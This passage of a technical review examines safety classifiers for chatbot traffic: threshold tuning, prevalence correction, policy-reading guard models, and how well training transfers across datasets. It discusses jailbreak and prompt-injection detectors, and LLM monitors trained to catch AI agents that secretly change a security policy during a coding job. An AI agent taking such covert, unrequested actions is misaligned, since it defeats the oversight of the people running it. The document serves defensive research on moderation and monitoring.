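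For F = 0.206, the formula gives a maximum AUPRC of 0.25, far below the measured 0.588, which requires F to be at least 0.46. If the service ranked prompts as well in the first test as in Inan and colleagues' test, some threshold would have given it an F1 of at least 46 even before the update. The threshold would then account for at least 25 of the 41 points.

Perspective API had the same problem. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, it caught 2.7% of toxic prompts and had an F1 of 5.3. At the 0.04 threshold that Lin and colleagues used as a filter, it missed only one of the 48 toxic examples in their trial. In the first stage of annotation, 2,931 of 7,599 prompts scored above 0.04. If toxic prompts were as common among all 7,599 as in the trial, about 18% of those 2,931 were toxic, which implies an F1 of about 31. The 0.04 threshold was meant to miss almost nothing, so a threshold between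 0.04 and 0.7 would probably give a higher F1.

Changing the threshold cannot change how a classifier ranks messages. Of the 362 toxic prompts in the test half, the moderation service caught about 253 at a threshold of 0.02, with about 209 false alarms. The trained model caught about 307, with about 78 false alarms. Lowering the service's threshold further could catch more toxic prompts, but only with even more false alarms.

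### Correcting for prevalence

If prevalence were the only difference between the training data and the live chatbot, an operator could calculate the new threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the correction from Bayes' theorem, assuming that harmful messages look the same in both places, as do harmless ones. With two classes, it becomes

target odds = source odds × (target prior odds / source prior odds)

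Here the odds are p / (1 − p), and the prior odds are the same ratio computed from the prevalence. The formula also assumes that the classifier is calibrated on data like its training data, so that, for example, 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 are harmful.

Suppose half the training examples were harmful, so the source prior odds are 1. At ToxicChat's prevalence of 7.1%, the target prior odds are 0.071 / 0.929, or 0.076. A message with a score of 0.8 has source odds of 4 and target odds of 0.31, which is a 23% probability of being harmful. A message is more likely harmful than not when its source odds exceed 13.1, so the classifier should flag scores above about 0.93.

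That threshold minimises total errors, which is different from maximising F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, for calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best attainable F1. If the best F1 is 0.82, the classifier should flag at a corrected probability of 0.41, which corresponds to an original score of 0.90, still far above the usual 0.5.

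Some guard models assume that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, which measures how well a text fits the label "unsafe" and how well it fits "safe". It flags the text if the logarithm of the ratio is above zero, which is the right rule only when the two classes are equally common. In ToxicChat, safe texts outnumber unsafe ones 13.1 to 1, so the threshold should be ln(13.1), or about 2.6. LLaDA-Guard has the best average F1 among the guard models tested in the paper but not the best average AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so part of its lead in F1 comes from its choice of threshold.

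The correction is reliable only if the model is well calibrated. Lek and colleagues report an expected calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) of 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, a rival model. With errors that large, a calculated threshold is at best a starting point.

The correction raises the threshold for a classifier trained on half-harmful data, but OpenAI's service needed a much lower one. Its scores may instead have suited OpenAI's own traffic, where 3.4% of randomly sampled texts were harmful. The correction would then lower the threshold, but not nearly enough. Lipton and colleagues' rule gives a corrected threshold of 0.31 for a best F1 of 0.61, and converting it back from 7.1% to 3.4% prevalence gives 0.17, whereas LMSYS used 0.02. The service gave toxic chatbot prompts much lower scores than prevalence can explain, so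 differences in language and policy must account for much of the problem.

### The right direction varies between classifiers

Other classifiers flag too much on real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a chatbot's internal activity. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of 200 harmless prompts from a curated set of instructions. On harmless ToxicChat prompts, one detector wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chatbot it was monitoring. The prevalence of harmful prompts cannot be the cause, because the false alarm rate depends on harmless prompts alone. The detector tended to give real users' harmless prompts higher suspicion scores than the curated ones.

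*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, reports the opposite for two fine-tuned guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B. Their F1 peaked at thresholds around 0.1, so testing them at 0.5 made them look worse than they were. Changing the threshold made little difference for Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model with no guard training. This may be because its scores cluster near 0 and 1, as they did for the reasoning model that Chegini and colleagues tested.

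Tuning the threshold sometimes gains little, even when scores are spread out. *FanarGuard* (2025), which presents an Arabic and English moderation filter, chose one threshold for each version of the model on its training data and used it on five public benchmarks. It reports that not tuning the threshold for each benchmark lowered average F1 by only 1.2% to 2.4%. An operator needs at least some labelled traffic of its own to find out whether its classifier will behave like FanarGuard or like OpenAI's service.

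### How many labels does a threshold need?

A threshold is a single number, while the LoRA-Guard add-on for Llama 2 has 4.2 million trained parameters. An operator that wants to limit false alarms can set the threshold using only harmless conversations. With 200 of them, a threshold meant to flag 5% depends on the ten highest scores, and the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. With 1,000, the range narrows to about 3.6% to 6.4%. A 1% limit is harder to set accurately, because 1,000 conversations leave a range of roughly 0.4% to 1.6%, which is wider relative to the target.

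An operator doesn't have to read most of those conversations. In a random sample of 1,000 at ToxicChat's prevalence, about 929 are harmless, and a 5% limit allows 46 false alarms. At most 117 conversations would then score above the threshold, even if all 71 harmful ones did. The operator could rank the sample by score and label from the top until it reached the 46th harmless conversation.

A threshold that maximises F1 also depends on the harmful examples, and with 71 of them, a recall of 80% can be measured only to within about 9 points. That is precise enough to show that the default threshold catches 12% of harmful examples, but not to make fine adjustments. Setting a separate threshold for each category of harm multiplies the number of examples needed.

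Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, show that tuning the thresholds of only one classifier can give it a misleading lead over another. They compared Baszta, a Polish safety classifier with five categories of harm, with a rival, Sójka, on 520 adversarial Polish prompts. With thresholds fitted on 172 of the prompts, Baszta had a macro F1 of 0.699 on the rest, against a published 0.619 for Sójka at its default threshold of 0.5. When they tuned both classifiers on the same 187 prompts, Sójka scored 0.782 and Baszta 0.712. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.263 in Sójka's favour to 0.046 in Baszta's, so neither has a proven lead.

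They found that an earlier version of Baszta had a problem similar to that of OpenAI's service. On the developers' own validation data, sexual texts had an average score of 0.78 for that category, but on the adversarial prompts the average fell to 0.21. The ranking was still good, with an AUC of 0.93. For crime, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.19, but the AUC was only 0.72, so a better threshold could solve only part of the problem.

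Two standard recalibration methods, fitted on the developers' own data, raised macro F1 on the adversarial prompts only from 0.18 to about 0.22. Thresholds fitted to the adversarial prompts themselves raised it to 0.60, but this is an upper bound because the same prompts were used for testing.

Górski and colleagues credit a further improvement to temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw score by a constant T before converting it to a probability. For the final model, thresholds alone gave a macro F1 of 0.603, and adding a temperature for each category raised it to 0.699. But dividing every score in a category by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so in principle a threshold alone can produce the same decisions. Temperature scaling probably helped because the search for thresholds was too coarse. The published thresholds are all multiples of 0.025, while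 the fitted crime threshold of 0.025 with T = 4.3 is equivalent to about 0.00000014 on the original scale. An operator that searches over its classifier's actual scores, instead of evenly spaced values, should not need temperature scaling.

The sample used for tuning also has to contain harmless text. Crime accounted for 505 of the 520 adversarial prompts, and the thresholds fitted on them made Baszta flag every safe text as crime. When Górski and colleagues refitted the same model on a balanced set, it wrongly flagged 5.5% of safe texts, but its macro F1 on the adversarial prompts fell to 0.496. A random sample of live traffic will contain plenty of harmless text because most traffic is harmless.

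An operator with no labels can try contextual calibration, which measures the model's lean towards one answer on an input with no content, then corrects for it. For a safe-or-unsafe verdict, this amounts to moving the threshold. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* reports that the method improved calibration on prompts for most of the guard models tested, with WildGuard the exception. But better calibration doesn't guarantee a better F1, and the correction cannot account for how common unsafe content is in the operator's traffic.

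### Giving the classifier a written policy

Llama Guard was an early guard model that could take a written policy as input. Each request contains a numbered list of harm categories, and the model is supposed to judge the conversation by that list alone. To train it to do this, Inan and colleagues randomly removed categories from the list. When they removed every category that an example violated, they changed the example's label to "safe".

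Llama Guard scored higher on OpenAI's evaluation set when it was given OpenAI's policy in the prompt, without further training. Its AUPRC was 0.837 with its own policy and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories. Adding descriptions and two to four examples per category, including harmless examples that looked harmful, raised it to 0.872, compared with 0.856 for OpenAI's own service. The full prompt removed about a fifth of the gap between Llama Guard's original score and a perfect one, and the descriptions and examples together contributed more than the category names. Eight categories need only 16 to 32 examples in total.

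The gain may have been small because the two policies already had a lot in common. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard scored an AUPRC of 0.626 with a brief description of the dataset's categories in its instructions, and fine-tuning on the data raised this to about 0.81. The short written policy therefore left at least 0.18 for training to recover. That gap probably came partly from the language in the data and partly from labelling conventions that the description left out, such as marking every jailbreak attempt as toxic.

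Newer models use written policies much better. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two open models that reason through a policy before giving a verdict. The smaller model scored an F1 of 79.9 on ToxicChat with a short handwritten policy, and the larger one scored 79.3. The general-purpose models they were built from scored 75.9 and 76.7, so the extra training in policy reading added only 3 or 4 points. GPT-5, a much stronger general model, scored 81.0.

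OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for developers who don't have enough samples to train a good classifier for each risk, and for uses where label quality matters more than speed. Other companies offer similar models, such as NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B*, which enforces whatever policy the user supplies.

A guard model that follows a written policy can only be as good as that policy. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, published in June 2026, compares a wide range of current guard models on ToxicChat and two other datasets without training any of them on the data. Artificial Analysis describes the analysis as independent, but it worked in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models compared. It published every policy it used, and none contains hints about a particular dataset.

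The policy for gpt-oss-safeguard lists nine kinds of harm, not including jailbreak attempts, and treats everything else as safe. If a user tells the chatbot to play a character with no ethical restrictions but asks for nothing harmful, a guard that follows this policy exactly should answer "safe", and ToxicChat would count that as a miss. About a quarter of ToxicChat's toxic prompts are jailbreaks. If none of them contained a listed harm, such a guard could catch at most about 75% of toxic prompts. The criteria for another model in the comparison, IBM's Granite Guardian, do mention jailbreak attempts, so some of the difference between the two models' scores may come from the wording. An operator can fix an omission like this by adding one sentence to the policy, without any labelled data.

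### Strict and loose modes

Qwen3Guard offers a simpler adjustment than changing a written policy. Qwen (2025), the language model team at Alibaba, trained it to sort messages into safe, unsafe and "controversial", which covers cases where reasonable policies differ. Strict mode treats controversial messages as unsafe, and loose mode treats them as safe.

The Qwen team found the controversial cases by changing the mix of safe and unsafe training examples. Doubling the proportion of safe examples made a model more permissive than training on a balanced set, as expected from the prevalence correction. The team therefore trained models with different mixes on one half of the data and had them label the other half. They marked an example controversial when the models disagreed.

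The choice of mode makes a large difference. On ToxicChat, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another safety dataset, the same model scores higher in strict mode, with 91.4 compared with 76.0 in loose mode. Aegis has a stricter labelling policy than ToxicChat and a much higher share of harmful prompts.

Qwen's reported average of 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks uses whichever mode did better on each one. With a single mode, the average is 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, which has no such switch. The same kind of unequal comparison misled Baszta's developers at first. An operator would still benefit from the switch, because it can choose the mode for its own traffic with a few hundred labels, which should be enough to detect a 14-point gap between the modes.

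These are F1 scores on ToxicChat for guard models that their developers did not adapt specifically to it, as reported by Qwen and OpenAI:

| Guard model | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 68.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 70.8 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 72.9 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 75.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, loose | 77.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 79.9 |
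| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 82.8 |

Newer and larger models do not always score higher. Llama Guard 4 scores 2.5 points below Llama Guard 3, although differences of two or three points mean little on a test with 362 toxic prompts. The smallest Qwen3Guard in loose mode beats models more than ten times its size. Some of these models, like WildGuard, may have been trained on similar conversations, and ToxicChat itself has been public since 2023.

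### Rules drawn from reported mistakes

An operator could also leave the guard unchanged and give it a growing list of corrections to read. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system. When users report mistakes, a stronger language model turns them into general rules, such as a rule that sharing public information is acceptable even for people in confidential jobs. Where similar cases have different correct answers, the system writes narrower rules for each answer. Before the guard judges a new case, the system adds the most relevant rules to the guard's instructions.

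A rule based on one report might be wrong, so LiSA keeps count of how often later reports support or contradict each general rule. If s reports support it and c contradict it, LiSA represents the rule's accuracy by the distribution

Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

and takes a value near the bottom of that distribution as its confidence. The guard sees the rule only if this value is high enough. At the 5th percentile, for example, one supporting report gives a confidence of 0.22 and ten give 0.76, although the rule has been right every time in both cases.

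Kim and colleagues simulated several days of use on two privacy benchmarks and one benchmark of harmful requests to AI agents. LiSA raised the average F1 of the guard, a small Gemini model, from 0.818 to 0.962, which recovers 79% of the loss if a perfect score is attainable. When they reversed 20% of the reported labels, the guard still reached 0.917 with the confidence check, but only 0.854 without it. A minority of wrong reports can therefore lower F1 substantially if the system acts on them immediately.

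These results may not carry over to a safety classifier for chatbot traffic. In the simulation, LiSA received feedback on the guard's mistakes at the end of every day. On a live chatbot, a user whose harmless question is blocked might complain, but a user whose jailbreak succeeds has no reason to. User reports would therefore mostly concern false alarms, and the rules drawn from them would gradually make the guard more permissive. To correct the misses as well, someone would have to search a sample of the traffic for them, which is the same labelling work that fine-tuning requires.

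### What is left for training

How much training can still add depends on where the operator starts. Among the models described earlier that were trained specifically on ToxicChat, the best F1 on it is 83. OpenAI's service scores 62 points lower at its 2023 default and about 22 points lower at a threshold of 0.02. Gpt-oss-safeguard with a short policy is about three points below the best trained model, and Qwen3Guard in loose mode matches it. In the published results, an operator that already uses a strong guard in the right mode has almost no F1 gap left to close by training on a few thousand labels.

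That comparison probably understates how much training could help, because the models trained on ToxicChat started from weaker base models than today's guards. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which they chose the best threshold and policy for a current guard, then fine-tuned it on ToxicChat and measured the additional gain. GuardReasoner's much higher score on corrected labels suggests that disputed labels also limit the possible gain.

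There is more room for improvement when the policy is complicated. In OpenAI's internal test of applying several policies at once, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got every label right for only 46.3% of the texts. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than its policy-reading models, especially on more complex risks.

Training also makes it possible to use a smaller model, which costs less to run. ToxicChat-T5-Large has fewer than a billion parameters, while gpt-oss-safeguard has 20 or 120 billion and reasons before it answers. OpenAI finds its policy-reading model too slow and expensive to run on everything, so it uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that the larger model should assess. On ToxicChat, ToxicChat-T5-Large reached about the same F1 as gpt-oss-safeguard after training on a few thousand labels.

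## Do the gains carry over to other chatbots?

The training gains measured so far come from labelling one chatbot's conversations and using the classifier on that same chatbot. A company with two chatbots could halve its labelling if one set of labels worked for both, and a company launching a new chatbot has no conversations of its own to label yet. Labels from one chatbot are more likely to help on another if the classifier learns how people talk to chatbots in general than if it mostly learns the habits of the first site's users and annotators.

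### An experiment with two sites

To find out, researchers could draw random conversations from two unrelated chatbots, A and B, over the same weeks, and have the same people label them all under one policy. They would fine-tune one copy of a guard model on A's conversations and another on an equal number of B's. Then they would test both copies and the original model on new conversations from each site. For chatbot B, the result would be

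share carried over = (B score after training on A − B score before training) / (B score after training on B − B score before training)

A share of 1 would mean A's labels help the classifier on B as much as B's own labels do. A share of 0 would mean they don't help, and a negative share would mean they make the classifier worse on B.

Both sites must be labelled under the same policy, because otherwise a low share could just mean that the two groups of annotators disagreed. The conversations also need to be sampled at random, since a selected sample may contain easier cases than the live traffic. The experiment, which nobody appears to have published, would take about 20,000 labels if both sites had training and test sets the size of ToxicChat's.

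### Two datasets from the same website

Hu and colleagues came closest to it in a side experiment. Their detector, MULI, uses the scores that a chatbot gives to the possible first tokens of its reply. They trained one version on ToxicChat and another on 6,535 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M they labelled themselves, then tested both on each dataset. The first row of the table shows a detector that uses only the score for the token "Cannot" and needs no labels. The last two columns give the share of toxic prompts each detector catches when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

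| Training data | AUPRC on ToxicChat | AUPRC on LMSYS | Caught on ToxicChat | Caught on LMSYS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.540 | 0.836 | 8.3% | 2.0% |
| ToxicChat | 0.913 | 0.959 | 42.5% | 31.3% |
| LMSYS | 0.796 | 0.982 | 33.4% | 66.9% |

If we treat the first row as the unadapted detector, training on ToxicChat labels achieved 84% of the possible AUPRC gain on the LMSYS prompts, and training on LMSYS labels achieved 69% of the possible gain on ToxicChat. These gains are encouraging, but AUPRC does not show the large loss at strict thresholds. With false alarms limited to 0.1%, the detector trained on ToxicChat caught less than half as many toxic LMSYS prompts as the one trained on LMSYS.

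The borrowed labels can also be judged by how many local labels would do the same job. On ToxicChat, the detector trained on 6,535 LMSYS prompts had about the same AUPRC as one trained on 20 to 50 ToxicChat prompts, so by that measure the borrowed labels were of almost no use. At the 0.1% limit, though, the LMSYS-trained detector did slightly better than every version trained on up to 2,000 ToxicChat prompts. Results at that limit are noisy, and Hu and colleagues trained each version only once, so the number of local labels that the borrowed ones could replace is very uncertain.

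The LMSYS prompts were easier, which probably explains some of the difference between the two directions. OpenAI's moderation service gave 71.5% of the toxic LMSYS prompts a score above 0.5, but only 14.9% of the toxic ToxicChat prompts. A detector trained on ambiguous cases can usually handle obvious ones, but one trained on obvious cases is less likely to handle ambiguous ones. Some of ToxicChat's advantage from local training may also come from duplicate prompts, because its random split can put copies of a jailbreak on both sides. Hu and colleagues grouped similar LMSYS prompts and kept each group on one side of the split.

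The two detectors also relied on different tokens. After training on LMSYS, the weight for "Sorry" was among the top 3% of all weights. It was in the top 7% after training on 10 or 100 ToxicChat prompts, but after training on the full ToxicChat training half, it fell into the range where weights are usually close to zero, and the detector relied on "Unable" and "Cannot" instead. More data from one site may have made the detector more specific to that site. But the different weights don't prove that the detectors learned different things, because the penalty used in training tends to favor one token among several that carry the same information.

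This experiment falls well short of the ideal one. Both datasets come from LMSYS's demonstration sites and partly from the same weeks, so they may share some users. Different annotators labelled the two datasets. About 26% of the LMSYS prompts were toxic, although OpenAI's service flags only about 5% of conversations in the full collection. Hu and colleagues must therefore have selected for toxic prompts, but they don't say how. If they used the OpenAI labels that come with the collection, that would explain why OpenAI's service did so well on these prompts, with an AUPRC of 0.976, higher than that of the detector trained on ToxicChat.

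No one seems to have run the same test with human-labelled conversations from WildChat, which would at least be a different website.

### LoRA-Guard's two-way test

Elesedy and colleagues tested transfer in both directions between ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation evaluation set, using LoRA-Guard, their small add-on for an existing chatbot. These are the median AUPRCs of three runs:

| Chatbot | OpenAI set, trained on it | OpenAI set, trained on ToxicChat | ToxicChat, trained on it | ToxicChat, trained on OpenAI set |
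|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

Training seems to transfer almost perfectly from real conversations to curated data, but very poorly in the other direction. Elesedy and colleagues suggest that ToxicChat may contain the kinds of harm found in the OpenAI set, but not vice versa. That would be a strong argument for labelling real conversations.

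The good half of the result is mostly an artefact of how Elesedy and colleagues handled missing labels. OpenAI's annotators left a category blank when they were unsure, and Elesedy and colleagues counted any text with a blank as harmful. About 31% of the texts in the set are harmful by the usual count. Under this rule, the figure in their test portion was about 76%, judging by one configuration that caught every harmful text with a precision of 0.76. A classifier that flags everything would have that precision if 76% of the texts were harmful.

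A random classifier would therefore have an AUPRC of about 0.76. The add-ons trained on ToxicChat did barely better, at 0.79 to 0.81, and their precision of 0.76 to 0.80 is about what random flags would achieve. Even the add-ons trained on the OpenAI set reached an AUPRC of only 0.83. Since there was very little in-domain gain to carry over, the small difference between the two columns doesn't show whether the gains transfer.

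The other half of the result is better supported. A random classifier scores about 0.07 on ToxicChat, so 0.19 to 0.39 is better than chance but far below 0.88 to 0.91. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both had an F1 of 44 on ToxicChat when asked for a verdict without any training, and 37 after training on the OpenAI set. The training apparently made them worse, though the three runs for Llama 3 varied so much that its score of 37 is hard to trust.

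However, the OpenAI set is a poor substitute for data from a second chatbot. It contains no chatbot traffic and no replies, while LoRA-Guard's ToxicChat examples combine the prompt with the reply. Only about 1,000 OpenAI texts were available for training, a quarter of the number from ToxicChat. The result shows that a classifier trained on a small curated set can perform poorly on live traffic, but not how well it would perform if trained on labelled data from another live chatbot.

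MULI transferred much better to the same OpenAI texts. Hu and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.858 for the version trained on ToxicChat and 0.875 for the version trained on LMSYS, compared with 0.870 for OpenAI's service. They don't report a score for an untrained version, so most of this accuracy may come from the chatbot's existing tendency to refuse.

### The same problem in the revised paper

In the later version of their paper, Elesedy and colleagues trained LoRA-Guard on BeaverTails, a set of about 30,000 prompts and replies labelled by crowdworkers. The prompts came from red-teaming, and a small language model wrote the replies. The add-ons had an AUPRC of 0.94 to 0.95 on BeaverTails, but only 0.30 to 0.40 on ToxicChat. So training on a curated set with nearly 25,000 training examples gave no better results on real prompts than training on one with 1,000.

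Elesedy and colleagues tested two possible explanations in ToxicChat itself. Many of its toxic prompts were followed by a refusal, so a guard that judges the whole exchange might call it safe, but scoring the prompts alone raised performance only slightly. Removing the jailbreaks did not raise performance. The remaining possible explanations are the dataset's language and its other labelling conventions.

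On the OpenAI set, the BeaverTails add-ons had an AUPRC of 0.85 to 0.86, which again looks like good transfer. But they caught between 51% and 56% of harmful texts while wrongly flagging between 47% and 52% of harmless ones, so at the default threshold their flags carried almost no information. The published rates also reveal how common harmful texts were in the test:

prevalence odds = precision / (1 − precision) × false-alarm rate / recall

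This gives odds of 4.4, or a prevalence of about 82%, for the add-on on Llama 3.1, and odds of 1.6, or 61%, for Llama Guard 3 8B in the same table. The revised paper describes removing the texts with ambiguous labels, which would give a prevalence near 61%. The LoRA-Guard rows still seem to include those texts as harmful. If so, 0.85 is only slightly better than chance, and the two groups of models in the table can't be compared.

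### When two datasets disagree about harm

A guard can also score badly on a second chatbot because the annotators of that chatbot's conversations followed different rules. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes monitors trained on WildGuard's data that flagged two ToxicChat requests, one for "bikini wallpapers" and one for a love story in which the girl dies. ToxicChat's annotators had labelled both harmless. The paper describes the monitors' flags as reasonable and attributes their lower F1 scores to the change in what is allowed.

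To fix this, an operator has to relabel the borrowed data under its own policy, or give the right instructions to a guard that reads a policy. Collecting better examples of how people write won't fix it.

A shared list of categories partly solves the problem. *CompanionSafe* (2026) presents CompanionGuard, a guard model for AI companions, the chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. The paper tests it on CompanionHarm, an outside set of 1,391 real companion conversations labelled under the same 13 categories. CompanionGuard was not trained on this set. It classified 73.5% of the conversations correctly, compared with 73.0% for Llama Guard 3 given the same policy, a difference of seven conversations. Since 971 of the 1,391 are safe, a program that always answered "safe" would be right 69.8% of the time.

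This is the closest published test to a company moving a guard from one chatbot to another of the same type, and the specialised guard had almost no advantage in accuracy. Policy may be part of the reason here too, because two teams can apply the same 13 categories differently.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

More systematic evidence comes from detectors of attacks on language models. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts include harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email or web page that an AI system reads). The harmless ones include business emails and ordinary instructions.

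The detectors were linear probes. Each text goes through a language model, and a simple classifier reads the model's internal activity h, a list of several thousand numbers, and computes a weighted sum:

score = w · h + bias

Fomin evaluated these probes in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, the training and test texts come from the same datasets. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the probe trains on all the datasets except one and is tested on the missing one, and the procedure repeats until every dataset has had its turn. (Fomin merged two nearly identical datasets for this, leaving 17.)

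| Language model | AUC, datasets seen | AUC, dataset unseen | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

With Llama, the probe ranked 8.8% of malicious-harmless pairs in the wrong order when the dataset was unseen, up from 0.4%.

Part of that increase may come from how the scores were combined. The unseen-dataset AUC pools predictions from 17 probes, each trained on slightly different data, so it compares a malicious text scored by one probe with a harmless text scored by another. If one probe gives consistently higher scores, the pooled AUC falls even though that probe ranks its own texts well. Fomin also reports that the best threshold varied widely across held-out datasets. An operator could correct that kind of error by setting a local threshold,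 without retraining.

The gap in plain accuracy varied even more. Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare a probe that had trained on the same source with one that had not:

| Dataset | Malicious | Accuracy, source seen | Accuracy, source unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
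| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two accuracy columns use somewhat different samples, but gaps of 16 to 25 points are too large for that to matter much. There was no reliable way to predict which datasets would see a drop in accuracy. In one unseen dataset of AI agent transcripts, probes on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks, while probes on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

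### Shortcut learning

Such gaps are probably due to shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but has little to do with the task. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious texts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier can label all of these texts correctly just by recognising their source. Every text from the Enron collection is a harmless business email, so a probe can learn that anything formatted like an office email is safe. That rule works perfectly in cross-validation but is dangerous in use, because attackers hide prompt injections in emails.

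Fomin trained a second classifier to identify the dataset each text came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

To find individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable concept. For each feature j, he compared its weight in the full probe with its weight after leaving out each dataset i:

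retention = smallest value over i of (weight of j without dataset i / weight of j with all datasets)

A feature with a retention near 1 is useful whichever datasets are present. A retention near zero or below means that the feature's usefulness depended on a single dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama probe, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5 and so count as shortcuts. Six of those 14 looked like good evidence of an attack because they fired more often on malicious texts, yet one of the six lost 97% of its weight when a single dataset was removed. The share of top features that count as shortcuts falls to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

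Deleting all 14 shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts he found cause the gap. Single-label datasets can't be the whole cause either, since the gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both labels.

Fomin tried seven standard fixes, including giving some examples more weight, balancing the two classes and domain-adversarial training. They changed the results on unseen datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst of them is the most informative. It finds the 16 directions in the model's activity that best identify the source dataset, collected in a matrix U, and removes them:

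h′ = h − U · Uᵀ · h

Removing those directions lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. If the removed directions carried only information about the source, accuracy would have stayed the same or risen. About 9% of the probe's weight vector lay in them, compared with 0.4% for random directions. The signs of an attack and the signs of its source partly overlap, so erasing one damages the other. The effect varied widely between datasets, with a gain of 21 points on one and a loss of 34 on another.

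Domain-adversarial training did much better in OpenAI's experiment when the only labels were public. This may be because OpenAI had unlabelled texts from the traffic it wanted to classify. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the method can only make the classifier ignore differences among the training datasets, and the held-out dataset may differ in some other way. An operator with a live chatbot is in the same position as OpenAI, because it can use its own unlabelled traffic for free.

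These gaps don't reliably predict the gap between two chatbots. Fomin's data are mostly attack benchmarks, and an email archive differs from a set of jailbreaks far more than one chatbot's traffic differs from another's. The datasets also define attacks differently. Fomin notes that the test can be too pessimistic or too optimistic when the datasets don't resemble production traffic. The warning about cross-validation does apply to operators, because cross-validation gave an AUC above 0.99 for every model and did not reveal the losses that followed.

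### Borrowing labels from a related task

Labels from other sources can still help when few are available from the target chatbot. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, studied this with Qwen3 models of 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. Each model reads a written criterion and a transcript, then answers "1" or "0". They trained the models on one task using low-rank adapters and tested them on another.

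The target task was to spot AI agents that took dangerous actions nobody had asked for, such as secretly changing a security policy during a coding job. The in-domain data came from two simulated environments in the ControlArena collection, and the tests came from two others. The outside data consisted of 50,000 synthetic conversations about cyberattacks, 50,000 about chemical weapons, and 25,000 film reviews.

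Training on the cyberattack conversations alone achieved 75% of the improvement from training on ControlArena, even though the policy, the format and the kind of misconduct all changed. The share carried over in the two-site formula is therefore 0.75. Of the outside datasets, the cyberattack conversations are the closest to the target task, and they transferred best.

Martin and Roger then added more and more cyberattack conversations to a fixed amount of in-domain ControlArena data. Performance was still improving when the cyberattack conversations outnumbered the ControlArena examples by 14 to 1. An operator with only a few hundred local labels therefore has a reason to keep labelled data from its other chatbots in the mixture, provided that each example comes with the policy under which it was labelled.

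Some of the gain may have nothing to do with harm. The model trained on film reviews did surprisingly well on a second test, about hidden side-tasks in a model's reasoning. The untrained model's scores were badly calibrated on that test, and training on almost any yes-or-no question may have improved the calibration. The harm data are also synthetic and the target is the behaviour of AI agents, so the 75% figure indicates what is possible between related tasks but is not an estimate for two chatbots.

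Other results suggest transfer can be much weaker. *UniGuard* (2026) added training examples based on one benchmark's safety policies to a small guard model. The model's score on that benchmark rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but its scores on two other benchmarks barely changed.

Whether the gains carry over probably depends more on how similar the two chatbots are than on the amount of data. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compares 19 guard models in eight domains, without training them, and finds that a model's strengths tend to hold within a domain. For instance, models that did well on messaging apps also did well on online communities and streaming, which belong to the same social media domain. Results varied much more across the whole benchmark, where the F1 of Amazon's Bedrock guardrail ranged from 28 to 80. Gains are thus more likely to carry over between two customer service bots than between a customer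 service bot and an AI companion.

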